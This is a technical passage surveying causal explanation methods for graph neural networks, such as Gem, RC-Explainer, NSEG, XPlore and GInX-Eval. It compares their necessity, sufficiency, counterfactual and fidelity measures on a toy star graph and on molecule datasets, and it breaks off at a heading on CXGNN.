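The everyday test for a cause is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose a committee passes a motion by five votes to three, where a tie would defeat it. The motion would still have passed if any one supporter had not voted. By the but-for test, then, nobody's vote caused the result, which can't be right, since without the five votes there would have been no majority. The star has the same structure. No single edge passes the test for the label "positive", because if one blue edge is removed, the others are enough to keep the label.

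Testing sets of edges avoids this problem, but it produces too many answers. Deleting any two blue edges flips the output, while deleting either one alone does not, so the star has ten minimal deletions. Two of these pairs may have no edge in common. A method that returns one pair has found only one of several causes of the prediction.

The size of the answer also depends on the question. The smallest set that suffices on its own has one edge, while flipping the output requires deleting at least two. A set that guarantees "positive" whichever of the other edges we delete or keep must contain four blue edges, because all three red edges may remain.

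A common fix for the but-for test lets us make other changes first. If we delete one blue edge, the output stays "positive", but each of the other four becomes decisive. An edge's degree of responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other edges we must delete before it becomes decisive. Every blue edge of the star has responsibility 1/2. The red edges have no responsibility, because deleting a red edge can never turn a "positive" star "negative".

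Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over the orders in which edges can be added instead. Starting from an empty graph, the edges are added one at a time, and an edge's value is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over all orders. For the sum, every blue edge gets +1 and every red edge −1, as before. For the label, a blue edge gets 0.33, because it changes the output to "positive" in about a third of all orders, and a red edge gets −0.22. The eight values add up to 1, the difference between the full star and the empty one. This treats the five blue edges alike and gives each some credit. But the user can't see from these averages that any two blue edges are enough to flip the output.

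### Scoring edges alone or in sequence

Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, built a method called Gem on single deletions. Its score for an edge is the increase in the model's loss when the edge is missing:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G \setminus e)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G)\big)$$

With the usual loss, $-\log$ of the probability given to the true class, a blue edge of the star scores 0.19 and a red edge scores −0.08. An edge from a grey leaf that sent a message of 0 would score 0. Gem's score therefore separates edges that count against the prediction from edges the model ignores, which a learned mask does not do.

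The $y$ in the formula is the true label, however, which matters when the model is wrong. Suppose the data set labelled our star "negative". The red edges would then score 0.92 and the blue ones −0.81, so Gem would rank the edges that favour the correct answer first and the edges that produced the mistake last. This ranking reasonably describes which edges help the model's accuracy, but it is backwards for someone who wants to know why the model answered "positive".

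Gem deletes edges only to prepare training data. It keeps the top-scoring edges of each training graph, subject to rules such as requiring a molecule's explanation to be connected, and trains a second network to reproduce these selections. The second network then explains new graphs without deleting anything, which takes 0.5 milliseconds per node on BA-Shapes, compared with 265 for GNNExplainer. With explanations of six edges, the size of the planted house, Gem preserved the prediction in 97.1% of cases on that data set, compared with 90.7% for PGExplainer and 88.2% for GNNExplainer. On the Mutag molecules, with 15 edges, Gem had no advantage over GNNExplainer (66.3% against 67.1%). Lin and colleagues fed the explanations to the model on their own, which tests whether the edges are sufficient for the prediction, whereas the loss difference that Gem uses as a score measures how much the prediction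 depends on each edge.

Ranking edges by their single effects can also fill an explanation with redundant edges, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, RC-Explainer, starts from an empty graph and adds one edge at a time. It scores each candidate by what it contributes to the edges already chosen, $G_{k-1}$:

$$A(e \mid G_{k-1}) = p(\hat{y} \mid G)\, \log \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1} \cup \{e\})}{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1})}$$

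In one molecule, a nitrogen–oxygen bond alone gave a predicted probability of 0.72 for "mutagenic", and adding a second raised it to 0.95. A nitrogen–carbon bond alone gave only 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised it to 0.35.

Trying every remaining edge at every step is slow on large graphs, so Wang and colleagues train a network to choose the edges. They use reinforcement learning, which tries sequences of edges and rewards good ones. The reward for an edge is its score, plus 1 if the subgraph so far yields the original prediction and minus 1 if it doesn't.

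On the star, the sequence begins with five blue edges, which score 0.33, 0.16, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. The model treats these edges identically, so their scores differ by a factor of more than 30 only because of their order in the sequence. The falling scores correctly show that each further blue edge adds less, but each score reflects an edge's position in the sequence rather than a property of the edge itself.

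In the main experiment, RC-Explainer kept 10% of the edges of each molecule in Mutagenicity, or about three or four bonds. The GNN, which had a test accuracy of 0.81, made its original prediction from these bonds alone in 98.6% of cases, compared with 86.8% for CXPlain, the best competing method, and 60.7% for GNNExplainer. RC-Explainer also came first on a set of Reddit discussion networks, but with only 47.2%. These are large gains in sufficiency, but the reward trained RC-Explainer for precisely this test, which a single blue edge of the star would also pass.

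### Necessity and sufficiency in one number

A pair of blue edges is both sufficient and necessary for "positive", and Cai and colleagues designed a method, NSEG, to find explanations of this kind. They take three quantities from the theory of causation. Write $Y_S$ for the output if we set the input to the explanation $S$, and $Y_{\bar S}$ for the output if we set it to something else. Then

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{\bar S} \neq \hat{y} \mid S,\, Y = \hat{y}\big)$$

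$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y_S = \hat{y} \mid \bar S,\, Y \neq \hat{y}\big)$$

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y_{\bar S} \neq \hat{y},\; Y_S = \hat{y}\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the output would have been different without the explanation, given that the explanation was present and the output was $\hat{y}$. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the explanation would have produced $\hat{y}$, given that the explanation was absent and the output was not $\hat{y}$. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the output would be $\hat{y}$ with the explanation and different without it.

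In most sciences nobody can measure PNS directly. A doctor can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient. But the chance that two things both happen is at least the sum of their separate chances minus 1, so

$$\text{PNS} \geq \max\big\{0,\; P(Y_{\bar S} \neq \hat{y}) + P(Y_S = \hat{y}) - 1\big\}.$$

If the explanation yields $\hat{y}$ with probability 0.9 and its absence yields another class with probability 0.8, PNS is at least 0.7. NSEG maximises this lower bound. Cai and colleagues prove that the bound equals PNS if the explanation never prevents $\hat{y}$ when it would have occurred without the explanation.

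We can run a GNN on the same graph as often as we like, which we can't do with a patient. For the star's label, the only uncertainty is what "something else" means. Cai and colleagues define it as any other subset of the edges, with all of them equally likely unless there is prior knowledge. The star has 256 subsets, of which 163 are "positive" and 93 "negative". Under this definition, every subset that yields "positive" has a PNS of 93/255, or about 0.36. One blue edge scores the same as two blue edges or all five, so the measure doesn't reflect necessity. Using probabilities in place of labels doesn't fix this, because the bound then depends only on $f(S)$ and increases with it.

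NSEG's algorithm works better than the definition because it doesn't follow the definition exactly. It learns a mask $M$ with weights between 0 and 1, as GNNExplainer does, and draws its alternatives by adding random noise to the inverted mask, $1 - M$. Without the noise, it would maximise $f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$. For the star's label, this difference is 0 for a single blue edge and 1 for each of the ten pairs, as we would want.

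Cai and colleagues tested NSEG on five data sets, using a score that is high only if an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. With the masks rounded at 0.5, the edge-only version scored 86.9% on BA-Shapes, compared with 43.7% for CF², an earlier method that balances necessity and sufficiency with weights set by hand. On Mutagenicity the difference was small (98.6% against 97.9%). NSEG scored lower than GNNExplainer on MSRC_21, a set of graphs made from images (78.8% against 92.6%).

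In the Tree-Cycles dataset, a node's class depends on whether it belongs to a planted ring. When a version of NSEG that also masks node features was tested there with fractional masks, applying the inverted mask changed every prediction. After the masks were rounded, removing the explanation changed only 21.6% of predictions. The fractional test had therefore greatly overestimated the effect of deleting whole edges.

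### The smallest change that flips the prediction

A counterfactual explanation answers the but-for question with a concrete edit. Given a graph $G$, the task is to find

$$G^* = \arg\min_{G'} d(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G),$$

where $f$ is the label and $d$ counts or weighs the changes. CF-GNNExplainer, which Lucic and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard method. De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, describe how it works. It multiplies each entry of the adjacency matrix by an adjustable weight, and rounds the weights to 0 or 1 before running the model, so the model always receives whole edges. The loss has one term that pushes the prediction away from its original class until it changes, and another that penalises the number of changes. On the star, a successful search would end at one of the ten pairs of blue edges.

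CF-GNNExplainer can only delete edges, because it multiplies entries of the adjacency matrix and the 0 for a missing edge always stays 0. Some predictions therefore have no counterfactual that it can find. For example, a hub with a single red leaf has a sum of −1. Deleting the edge gives 0, which is still "negative", so only a new link to a blue node or a change of colour can produce "positive". Similarly, deleting edges cannot turn a tree into a graph with a ring.

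XPlore, a method by De Sanctis and colleagues, removes this restriction. It stores the graph in the adjustable matrix, so an entry can change from 0 to 1 as well as from 1 to 0. It also multiplies the node features by a second adjustable matrix. After each step, XPlore runs the model on the edited graph and keeps the closest edit found so far that changes the prediction.

The researchers compared XPlore with six other methods on 18 data sets and measured validity, the percentage of graphs for which a method found a change that flips the prediction. XPlore had the highest validity, or shared it, on 17 of them. They also tested a version that adds and deletes edges but leaves the features alone, which separates the two extensions:

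| Data set | CF-GNNExplainer | Edges added or deleted | Edges and features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |
| AIDS | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

On Tree-Cycles, used here as a set of separate graphs to classify, the ability to add edges was almost all the explainer lacked. On PROTEINS and AIDS, adding edges hardly helped, but changing the node features did. This suggests that the models for those two data sets rely mainly on node features. An explainer restricted to edges would have found counterfactuals for almost none of the AIDS molecules. The CF-GNNExplainer figures come from a competitor's tests, which also had it search whole graphs, so they may understate how well it performs in its original setting, where it searched the neighbourhood of one node.

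XPlore has higher validity than other methods, but De Sanctis and colleagues report that its edits are generally larger, and they don't guarantee that an edited molecule obeys the rules of chemistry. The feature changes are especially hard to interpret. If a data set encodes "blue" as (1, 0) and "red" as (0, 1), multiplication can turn a blue leaf into (0.4, 0) or (−1, 0), but never into a red one. If the prediction flips at (−1, 0), it depends on that leaf's features, but (−1, 0) doesn't correspond to any real leaf's colour. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their counterfactuals still flip the prediction because the edited graph is unlike any graph in the training data.

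### Edges that matter only together

Two blue edges have no effect on the star's label separately but a decisive effect together. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to capture cases like this in real graphs. Their motivating example is the nitro group, whose bonds they expect to have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.

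The SeeExplainer method first divides the graph into groups of nodes. In a graph with $n$ nodes, it takes the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most edges as centres and assigns every other node to the nearest centre. It then keeps splitting a group in two as long as this raises the total ratio of edges to nodes. Next, it deletes each group as a whole and measures the drop in the model's score for the true class, and does the same for each edge between groups. The explanation consists of all groups and edges whose effect exceeds the average effect of deleting a single edge.

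Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten data sets with two architectures, using Fid⁺ minus Fid⁻ as the measure. It came first in all 20 comparisons. For a GIN trained on Mutagenicity, it scored 78.6 and the second-best method, Eig-Search, scored 55.6. They averaged the scores over five levels of sparsity, from 0.5 to 0.9, but SeeExplainer's score hardly changes between levels because it always returns the same subgraph. The comparison may therefore not be at equal sparsity, which matters because this measure doesn't penalise larger subgraphs.

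SeeExplainer also probably does not detect joint effects as such. It compares a group's effect with the average effect of one edge, but it should compare it with the sum of the effects of the group's own edges. On the star's sum, the average single effect is (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25. Two blue edges have a joint effect of 2, far above this threshold, even though their effects are additive and they do not interact.

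The grouping doesn't depend on the model either. The star has nine nodes, so SeeExplainer picks three centres, the hub and two leaves, and the other six leaves join the hub. Splitting the groups further doesn't raise the ratio. The largest group therefore always contains both blue and red edges, and we can't tell from its effect that the model compares the two colours.

Better evidence for joint effects comes from an experiment that left out either the groups or the edges between them. For the GIN on MUTAG, the full explanation scored 64.2, while the two parts scored 11.5 and 16.1. The full explanation scored higher than the two parts combined in 11 of the 20 comparisons. These explanations are clearly not fully additive, though the cause could be as simple as the star's threshold, where one edge is too few and two are enough.

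For small graphs, one can measure interactions directly. A typical Mutagenicity molecule has 31 bonds, and so 465 pairs of bonds. Computing $I(S)$ for every pair takes 465 runs of the model, plus 31 for the single deletions and one for the intact molecule. This would show which pairs interact without any prior grouping, but it would miss interactions among three or more bonds.

### Measured effects and predicted effects

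All these methods run the model on altered graphs at some stage, but they don't all give the user the result of an intervention:

| Method | Graphs on which it runs the model | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gem | Training graphs with one edge deleted | A second network's estimate for the new graph |
| RC-Explainer | Training subgraphs with and without one more edge | Edges chosen by a trained network |
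| NSEG | The graph under a fractional mask and its noisy inverse | The mask, rounded |
| CF-GNNExplainer and XPlore | Edited versions of the graph, with whole edges | An edit that changed the output |
| SeeExplainer | The graph with one group or edge deleted | All parts with an effect above the average |

Gem's first stage establishes more than its label, Granger causality, implies. The term comes from the study of time series, where one variable "Granger-causes" another if it improves predictions of the other even when all remaining information is already used. Establishing this doesn't require an intervention. Gem does intervene, since it deletes the edge and reruns the model, so its training scores are causal effects on the loss. For a new graph, however, Gem's explanation is a network's forecast of such effects, and the forecast may be wrong. RC-Explainer's choices for new graphs are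 forecasts too. In both cases the user can check by deleting the chosen edges and rerunning the model, which takes a few milliseconds.

NSEG has the weakest claim to measuring an edge's causal effect, though its causal theory is the most explicit. Its interventions set edges to fractional values, and the collapse on Tree-Cycles shows that the results need not hold for whole edges. SeeExplainer measures the effect of actually deleting each part, one at a time, but it doesn't use the parts' joint effect to choose which ones to combine into an explanation.

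The counterfactual methods come closest to making a causal claim that a user can take literally. Running the model on the graph without two of its edges can confirm the claim "If these two edges had been missing, the output would have been 'negative'." The claim covers only that edit to that graph, and it doesn't imply that other edges mattered less, since edges can be redundant.

Explainers labeled causal also overlap with other explainers in both method and performance. Wang and colleagues conclude that causal explainers generally perform better than statistical ones, a group that includes gradients and learned masks, but their own results are mixed. Averaged over all explanation sizes on Mutagenicity, the mask-based PGExplainer preserved the prediction in 89.9% of cases, compared with 88.6% for CXPlain and 73.7% for PGM-Explainer, which are both in the causal group. GNNExplainer, which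 also learns a mask, reruns the model on an altered graph at every step of its search, and for the star's sum a plain gradient gives exactly the effects of deletion.

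## Deleted edges and unfamiliar graphs

Deleting edges and rerunning the model gives a definite number, but many researchers doubt that it measures what the deleted edges contributed. Their objection has four steps:

1. To find out what a set of edges contributes to a prediction, we delete that set, or everything else, and rerun the model.
2. The graph that remains may be unlike every graph the model was trained on.
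3. Training makes a model accurate on graphs like the training graphs and hardly constrains its output on others.
4. The output may therefore change because the graph is unfamiliar, even if the deleted edges carried no evidence for the prediction.

The usual name for such a difference between the training graphs and the graphs a model later receives is distribution shift.

To see the problem on the star, suppose we train a model only on stars with 6 to 12 leaves, and it ends up computing

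$$s = b - r - 2\max(0,\; 6 - n),$$

where $n = b + r$ is the number of edges at the hub. The last term is 0 on every training star, so the model behaves there exactly like our original one. A trained network could easily contain such a term. A hidden unit that outputs 0 on all the training graphs usually gets no gradient, so training leaves it as it was at the random start.

If we delete every edge except one blue edge, the original model has a sum of 1 and outputs "positive", while the new model has a sum of 1 − 2 × 5 = −9 and outputs "negative". The edge is therefore sufficient only for the original model, although the two models agree on every star of normal size. Deleting one or two edges doesn't cause this problem here, since the star still has at least six. The risk is greatest when a test keeps only a small explanation.

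A trained network can give a low probability to the correct class even when it is shown the part of the graph that defines that class. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, trained a model on TR3, a set of 3,000 artificial graphs that each join a random tree to one of three motifs, such as a house or a ring. They took one graph that the model classified as "house" and gave the model only the planted house, and it assigned "house" a probability of 0.21. It assigned "house" a probability of 0.70 when given another fragment that contained less of the evidence. The model also classified many different fragments as "ring". *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) therefore warns that a low fidelity score may reflect a model that generalises poorly, and relies mainly on human annotations to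 judge explanations.

### Completing the subgraph

Wu and colleagues describe the problem as one of confounding. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither affects the other, as rain does with open umbrellas and wet pavements. Their causal diagram is

$$G \rightarrow G_S \leftarrow D \rightarrow Y, \qquad G_S \rightarrow Y.$$

Here $G$ is the full graph, $G_S$ the explanatory subgraph, $Y$ the prediction and $D$ the distribution shift. According to an appendix, $D$ combines the training data, the model's weights and the explanation method. On this view, $D$ influences both which subgraph the explainer selects and how the model responds to it, so the model's output on the subgraph doesn't isolate the subgraph's own effect.

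The standard remedy is to compare cases with the same value of the confounder, but nobody can measure $D$. Wu and colleagues instead use the front-door adjustment, which requires an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect and that the confounder does not influence. Their intermediate variable is a surrogate $G_S^*$, a realistic full graph that contains the subgraph. With $do(\cdot)$ for an intervention, the formula is

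$$P\big(Y \mid do(G_S = g)\big) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(Y \mid g^*, g')\, P(g').$$

The outer sum runs over the possible completions $g^*$ of the subgraph $g$, weighting each by its probability. The inner sum averages the prediction for a completion over all subgraphs $g'$ that might have produced it.

For a fixed model, the inner sum makes no difference because the output depends only on the input graph, so $P(Y \mid g^*, g')$ is the same for every $g'$. The formula therefore reduces to the average output over realistic completions. This is the same kind of average that an earlier method called FIDO uses for images, although Wu and colleagues contrast their formula with it.

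On the star, the average is easy to compute. Suppose that all stars have eight leaves and that a fair coin decides each leaf's colour. With no edges fixed, 36% of such stars are "positive". The table shows what happens when we keep some of the blue edges and either run the model on them alone or fill in the missing leaves at random:

| Edges kept | Original model, edges alone | New model, edges alone | Completed stars that are "positive" (both models) |
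|---|---|---|---|
| One blue | 1, positive | −9, negative | 50% |
| Two blue | 2, positive | −6, negative | 66% |
| Five blue | 5, positive | 3, positive | 100% |

The two models now get the same scores. A single blue edge also no longer counts as a perfect explanation, because it only raises the chance of "positive" from 36% to 50%.

Real completions have to come from a learned generator. In Wu and colleagues' generator, an encoder reads the full graph and the subgraph and gives each node a random vector, and a decoder turns each pair of vectors into the probability of an edge. The generator learns to restore deleted edges and to make its graphs hard to distinguish from real ones. Another term in its loss groups graphs of the same class together. Because the encoder reads the full graph and this term favours class information, a completion may contain evidence that was not in the subgraph.

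The researchers ranked six explainers by the model's output on their subgraphs, first alone and then completed, and compared both rankings with a reference. For TR3 and a set of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the reference was the share of selected edges that belonged to the motif or digit. Completing the subgraphs raised the rank correlation from 0.011 to 0.943 on TR3 and from −0.142 to 0.943 on the digits. With six explainers, 0.943 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent explainers. For sentences from film reviews, where 70 volunteers chose the best explanations, the correlation rose only from 0.657 to 0.714.

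These rankings reflect small differences, however. On the digits, the six explainers scored between 10.8% and 12.3% with completion, and a model that spread its probability evenly over the ten digits would score 10%. Completion also recovered only part of the lost score on TR3, where the planted motifs scored 0.438 alone and 0.603 when completed, compared with 0.958 for the full graphs. One reason may be that the generator can add edges only between nodes already in the subgraph. A single edge of the star contains only the hub and one leaf, so the generator couldn't restore any of the missing leaves.

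### Deleting a small random part

A simpler way to stay close to the training graphs is to delete less. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the nitro group in MUTAG has only two bonds, far fewer than a whole molecule. They replace the two fidelity scores with averages over random deletions:

$$\text{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(G_S)\big)\big]$$

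$$\text{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f\big(G_S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus G_S)\big)\big]$$

$E_\alpha$ picks each edge of a set independently with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the first score deletes about a tenth of the explanation's edges. With $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, the second keeps the whole explanation and about nine tenths of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph intact, which avoids distribution shift but makes both scores always 0.

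If the explanation for the star is all five blue edges, a deletion rate of 0.1 removes two or more of them in 8.1% of samples, which flips the label. Fewer than six edges remain in only 0.9% of samples. For an explanation with two blue edges, the label flips in 1% of samples. The ordinary Fid⁺ is 1 for both explanations. The random version distinguishes them, although it favours the larger explanation.

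Zheng and colleagues tested their scores by damaging correct explanations. They took planted or known motifs from four data sets, deleted up to 90% of the motif's edges and added up to 90% of the other edges. They checked whether an explanation's score worsened with its distance from the true motif. A perfect Fid⁺ score would have a rank correlation of −1 with this distance. Across two architectures and four data sets, the correlation for the ordinary Fid⁺ ranged from −1.00 to 1.00 and had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases. For the random version, it was −0.99 or lower in seven.

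The eighth case was a GIN on a data set with planted grids, where both versions had a correlation of exactly 1 and so ranked the most damaged explanations highest. The researchers suggest that this architecture generalises poorly on that task. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the model gives the best possible answer on typical graphs, and that the chance of such an answer declines gradually as more edges separate a graph from the nearest typical one.

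Small deletions can also miss redundant evidence. In a star with ten blue leaves and one red one, the label flips only if at least nine blue edges disappear. At a deletion rate of 0.1, this happens about once in 100 million samples, so Fid⁺ on the label is practically 0, although deleting all ten blue edges would flip the label. The user has to choose the deletion rates, and a rate low enough to keep the graph familiar to the model may be too low to show the combined effect of the edges in the explanation. The method also needs many more runs of the model, and Zheng and colleagues used 50 samples.

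### Retraining on the reduced graphs

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, make the reduced graphs familiar by training the model on them. An explainer first ranks the edges of every graph in the data set. The procedure then deletes the top-ranked fraction $t$ from all training and test graphs, trains the model further on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

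$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t)$$

If accuracy stays high, the model can do without the deleted edges, but if it drops, they contained information that the remaining edges can't replace. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to losses at small values of $t$, so it favors explainers that rank the most informative edges first.

Amara and colleagues' test on artificial graphs containing either houses or grids gives the clearest evidence for the objection. They deleted edges with the motif edges first, with the motif edges last, and in random order. Without further training, accuracy fell in all three cases, even when the deleted edges were irrelevant to the label. With further training, deleting those irrelevant edges did no damage, so part of the original loss came from the unfamiliar graphs. Deleting the motif edges still caused a sharp drop once a tenth of all edges were gone.

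They then compared explainers on six data sets and concluded that several popular ones, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, PGExplainer and occlusion, did no better than a random ranking. Occlusion hides parts of the input and records the effect, much like the single deletions that Gem uses. But the test may not be sensitive enough to support this conclusion. On every data set with known motifs except Benzene, random deletion hurt accuracy about as much as deleting the correct motif, so even a perfect explainer would have scored about the same as a random ranking. The paper also describes PGExplainer elsewhere as performing well on the same score.

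A more basic problem is that retraining produces a different model. If a molecule contains two signs of toxicity and the original model uses only one, the retrained model can learn to use the other when the first is deleted. Accuracy then stays high, although the original prediction depended entirely on the deleted sign. The GInX score therefore measures how much information about the label the deleted edges carry that the rest of the graph does not. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) excludes retraining from its framework because retraining changes the model as well as the input.

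Retraining can even let a model learn the label from which edges were deleted. Suppose an explainer selects the blue edges of every "positive" star and the red edges of every "negative" one. After we delete them, the "positive" stars have only red edges and the "negative" stars only blue ones. Apart from stars of a single colour, which lose all their edges, a retrained model can predict the label from the remaining colour with perfect accuracy. The deleted edges then score as unimportant. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for occasional checks of explainers and ground truths, not as a routine measure.

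### Editing graphs realistically

Di Mauro and colleagues observe that robust fidelity and GInX-Eval change the test, not the explanation. Another option is to change the explanation to a realistic graph with a different prediction. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) do this with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to undo random changes to atoms and bonds. They train it on graphs labelled with the classifier's own predictions, so a user can ask it for a graph of either class.

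Their method, GDCE-I, then edits a molecule in three steps. It first adds random changes to the molecule over many rounds and saves every intermediate graph. Next, it works out which random numbers would make the diffusion model retrace these rounds backwards and restore the original molecule exactly. Finally, it repeats the backward pass with the same random numbers but with the opposite class as the target. Each atom or bond takes the type

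$$\arg\max_k\, \big[\log p(k \mid G^t, y') + g_k\big],$$

where $G^t$ is the current noisy graph, $y'$ the new target class and $g_k$ the stored random number for type $k$. If the target stays the same, every atom and bond returns to its original type. If the target changes, an atom or bond takes a new type only where this shifts the probabilities enough to outweigh the stored numbers. GDCE-I tries increasing amounts of noise and stops at the first edit that changes the classifier's prediction.

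Bechtoldt and Bender compared the method with earlier ones on molecules from Mutagenicity, using the same classifier for all. They also trained a second classifier to see whether it agreed that the edited molecule belonged to the new class:

| Method | Prediction flipped | Second classifier agrees | Second classifier agrees and molecule is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
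| XPlore | 92.2% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| D4Explainer, an earlier diffusion method | 13.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |

XPlore finds an edit that flips the prediction for nearly every molecule, but very few of its edited graphs could be real molecules. The comparison puts XPlore at some disadvantage because it doesn't choose bond types, so the researchers had to treat every bond it added as a single bond.

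A separate test used 116 molecules that the classifier labelled mutagenic and that had a nitro group on a benzene ring. GDCE-I flipped the prediction for 115 of them, and 93.0% of its edits changed this motif, for example by replacing the nitro group with SO₂. About 72% of the edited graphs were valid molecules. The realism seems to come more from the diffusion model than from the stored random numbers. Without the stored numbers, 80.4% of edits both flipped the prediction and gave a valid molecule, compared with 81.6% for the full method. Steering harder towards the target class raised the flip rate from 97.0% to 99.8%, but lowered the valid share among flipped molecules from 84.1% to 77.6%.

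Validity here means that the atoms and bonds obey chemical rules, but the molecule may still not resemble the training data. Each data set needs its own diffusion model, and Bechtoldt and Bender expect little benefit on artificial graphs with planted motifs. A realistic edit usually replaces part of the graph, so its effect combines removing the old part with adding the new one, as with painting a leaf of the star instead of deleting its edge.

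### Which intervention answers the question

Wu and colleagues' claim that distribution shift is a confounder is hard to defend for a single trained model. A confounder has to vary and has to affect the outcome other than through the variable we set. Here we set the input, and the output depends only on that input and the model's fixed weights. The probability of 0.21 for the planted house is therefore exactly the effect of giving this model only that house, regardless of how the explainer found it or how strange the graph is. $D$ could vary across models with different weights, but the user wants an explanation of one model.

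Researchers still disagree about which intervention the user cares about, and realistic completions also have a drawback. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses the same choice for models that take a list of features. They argue that a method that drops some features should average over those features' values without regard to the ones it keeps, because conditioning on the kept features, as a realistic completion does, confuses observing the kept features' values with setting them.

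Suppose grey leaves, whose message is 0, occur in the training data only when blue leaves outnumber red ones. A realistic completion of a single grey edge is then always "positive", so the edge gets credit even though it doesn't affect the model's output. If we draw the other leaves independently of the grey one, the edge gets no credit, but many of the resulting stars combine a grey leaf with a red majority, which never occurs in the training data. Whenever parts of a graph are correlated, we have to choose between realistic graphs and scores that reflect only what the model uses.

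Wu and colleagues could best defend their worry by dropping the word "confounder". In the model trained on stars of 6 to 12 leaves, the sum of −9 for a single blue edge comes from a term that was 0 on the full star. Deleting the other edges really does produce this sum, but the sum doesn't explain why the model classified the full star as "positive", because the term had no influence there. A deletion can both remove evidence and trigger a computation that played no part in the original prediction, and the score doesn't separate the two effects. Amara and colleagues' result for irrelevant edges suggests that this happens in practice.

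Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which comparisons to make, so the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the main reasons. Because the notice explains why an application failed, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the threshold for approval. Similarly, a chemist who wants to know how to change a molecule needs to compare it with other possible molecules. An engineer whose model must still work when some lines of a power grid are missing has good reason to study edge deletions directly.

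Anyone who uses deletion to explain a prediction on an ordinary graph can at least run a control by deleting the same number of edges from the bottom of the explainer's ranking and rerunning the model. If the output changes as much as it did when the top-ranked edges were deleted, either the ranking is wrong or the model is reacting to an unfamiliar graph, and the fidelity score does not support the explanation.

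## Causes of the model's output and causes of the label

Rerunning a model on altered graphs shows what causes the model's output. A chemist usually wants to know what causes the label, for example which part of a molecule makes it mutagenic. Papers on GNN explanation often treat these two questions as one.

Each question has its own causal model. Let $Y$ be the label, $C$ the part of the graph that determines it, and $\hat{Y}$ the model's output for the whole graph $G$:

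$$Y = f_Y(C), \qquad \hat{Y} = f(G).$$

Chemistry determines the labelling function $f_Y$, while training produces the model $f$. Training pushes $f$ to agree with $f_Y$ on the training graphs, but the loss does not depend on which parts of the graph $f$ uses to do so. We can intervene on the input of $f$ by rerunning the model, but intervening on the input of $f_Y$ requires making the altered molecule and running the Ames test, which measures whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria.

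### The green leaf

Suppose some stars also have a green leaf. The label is still "positive" if blue leaves outnumber red ones, so the green leaf doesn't affect it. But 95% of the positive stars in the training data have a green leaf, and only 5% of the negative ones do. A counting model compares the numbers of blue and red leaves, as before. A green-leaf model outputs "positive" if there is a green leaf and "negative" otherwise. It classifies 95% of the training stars correctly and would do just as well on test stars from the same source.

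For a star with five blue leaves, three red ones and a green one, both models correctly output "positive". Interventions tell them apart:

| Change to the star | Label | Counting model | Green-leaf model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | positive | positive | positive |
| Delete the green leaf | positive | positive | negative |
| Paint one blue leaf red | negative | negative | positive |

If an explainer returns the blue leaves for the green-leaf model, it has found the cause of the label instead of the cause of the model's output. Measuring fidelity reveals the error, because the output turns "negative" when only the blue edges are kept and stays "positive" when they are removed. The blue edges are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the "positive" output. An explainer that returns the green edge is right about the model, and its user learns that the model is unreliable.

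*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a chemical example of the problem. Most mutagenic molecules in the training data contain carbon rings, so a GNN may learn to predict "mutagenic" from the rings and then fail on harmless molecules that have them. The paper treats the nitro group as the cause and the rings as a shortcut. Other researchers who use such molecules count carbon rings as part of the correct explanation, and *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* lists an aromatic nitro group, one attached to such a ring, among the causes. Analysing a GNN can't settle this disagreement because it is about chemistry.

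### CXGNN

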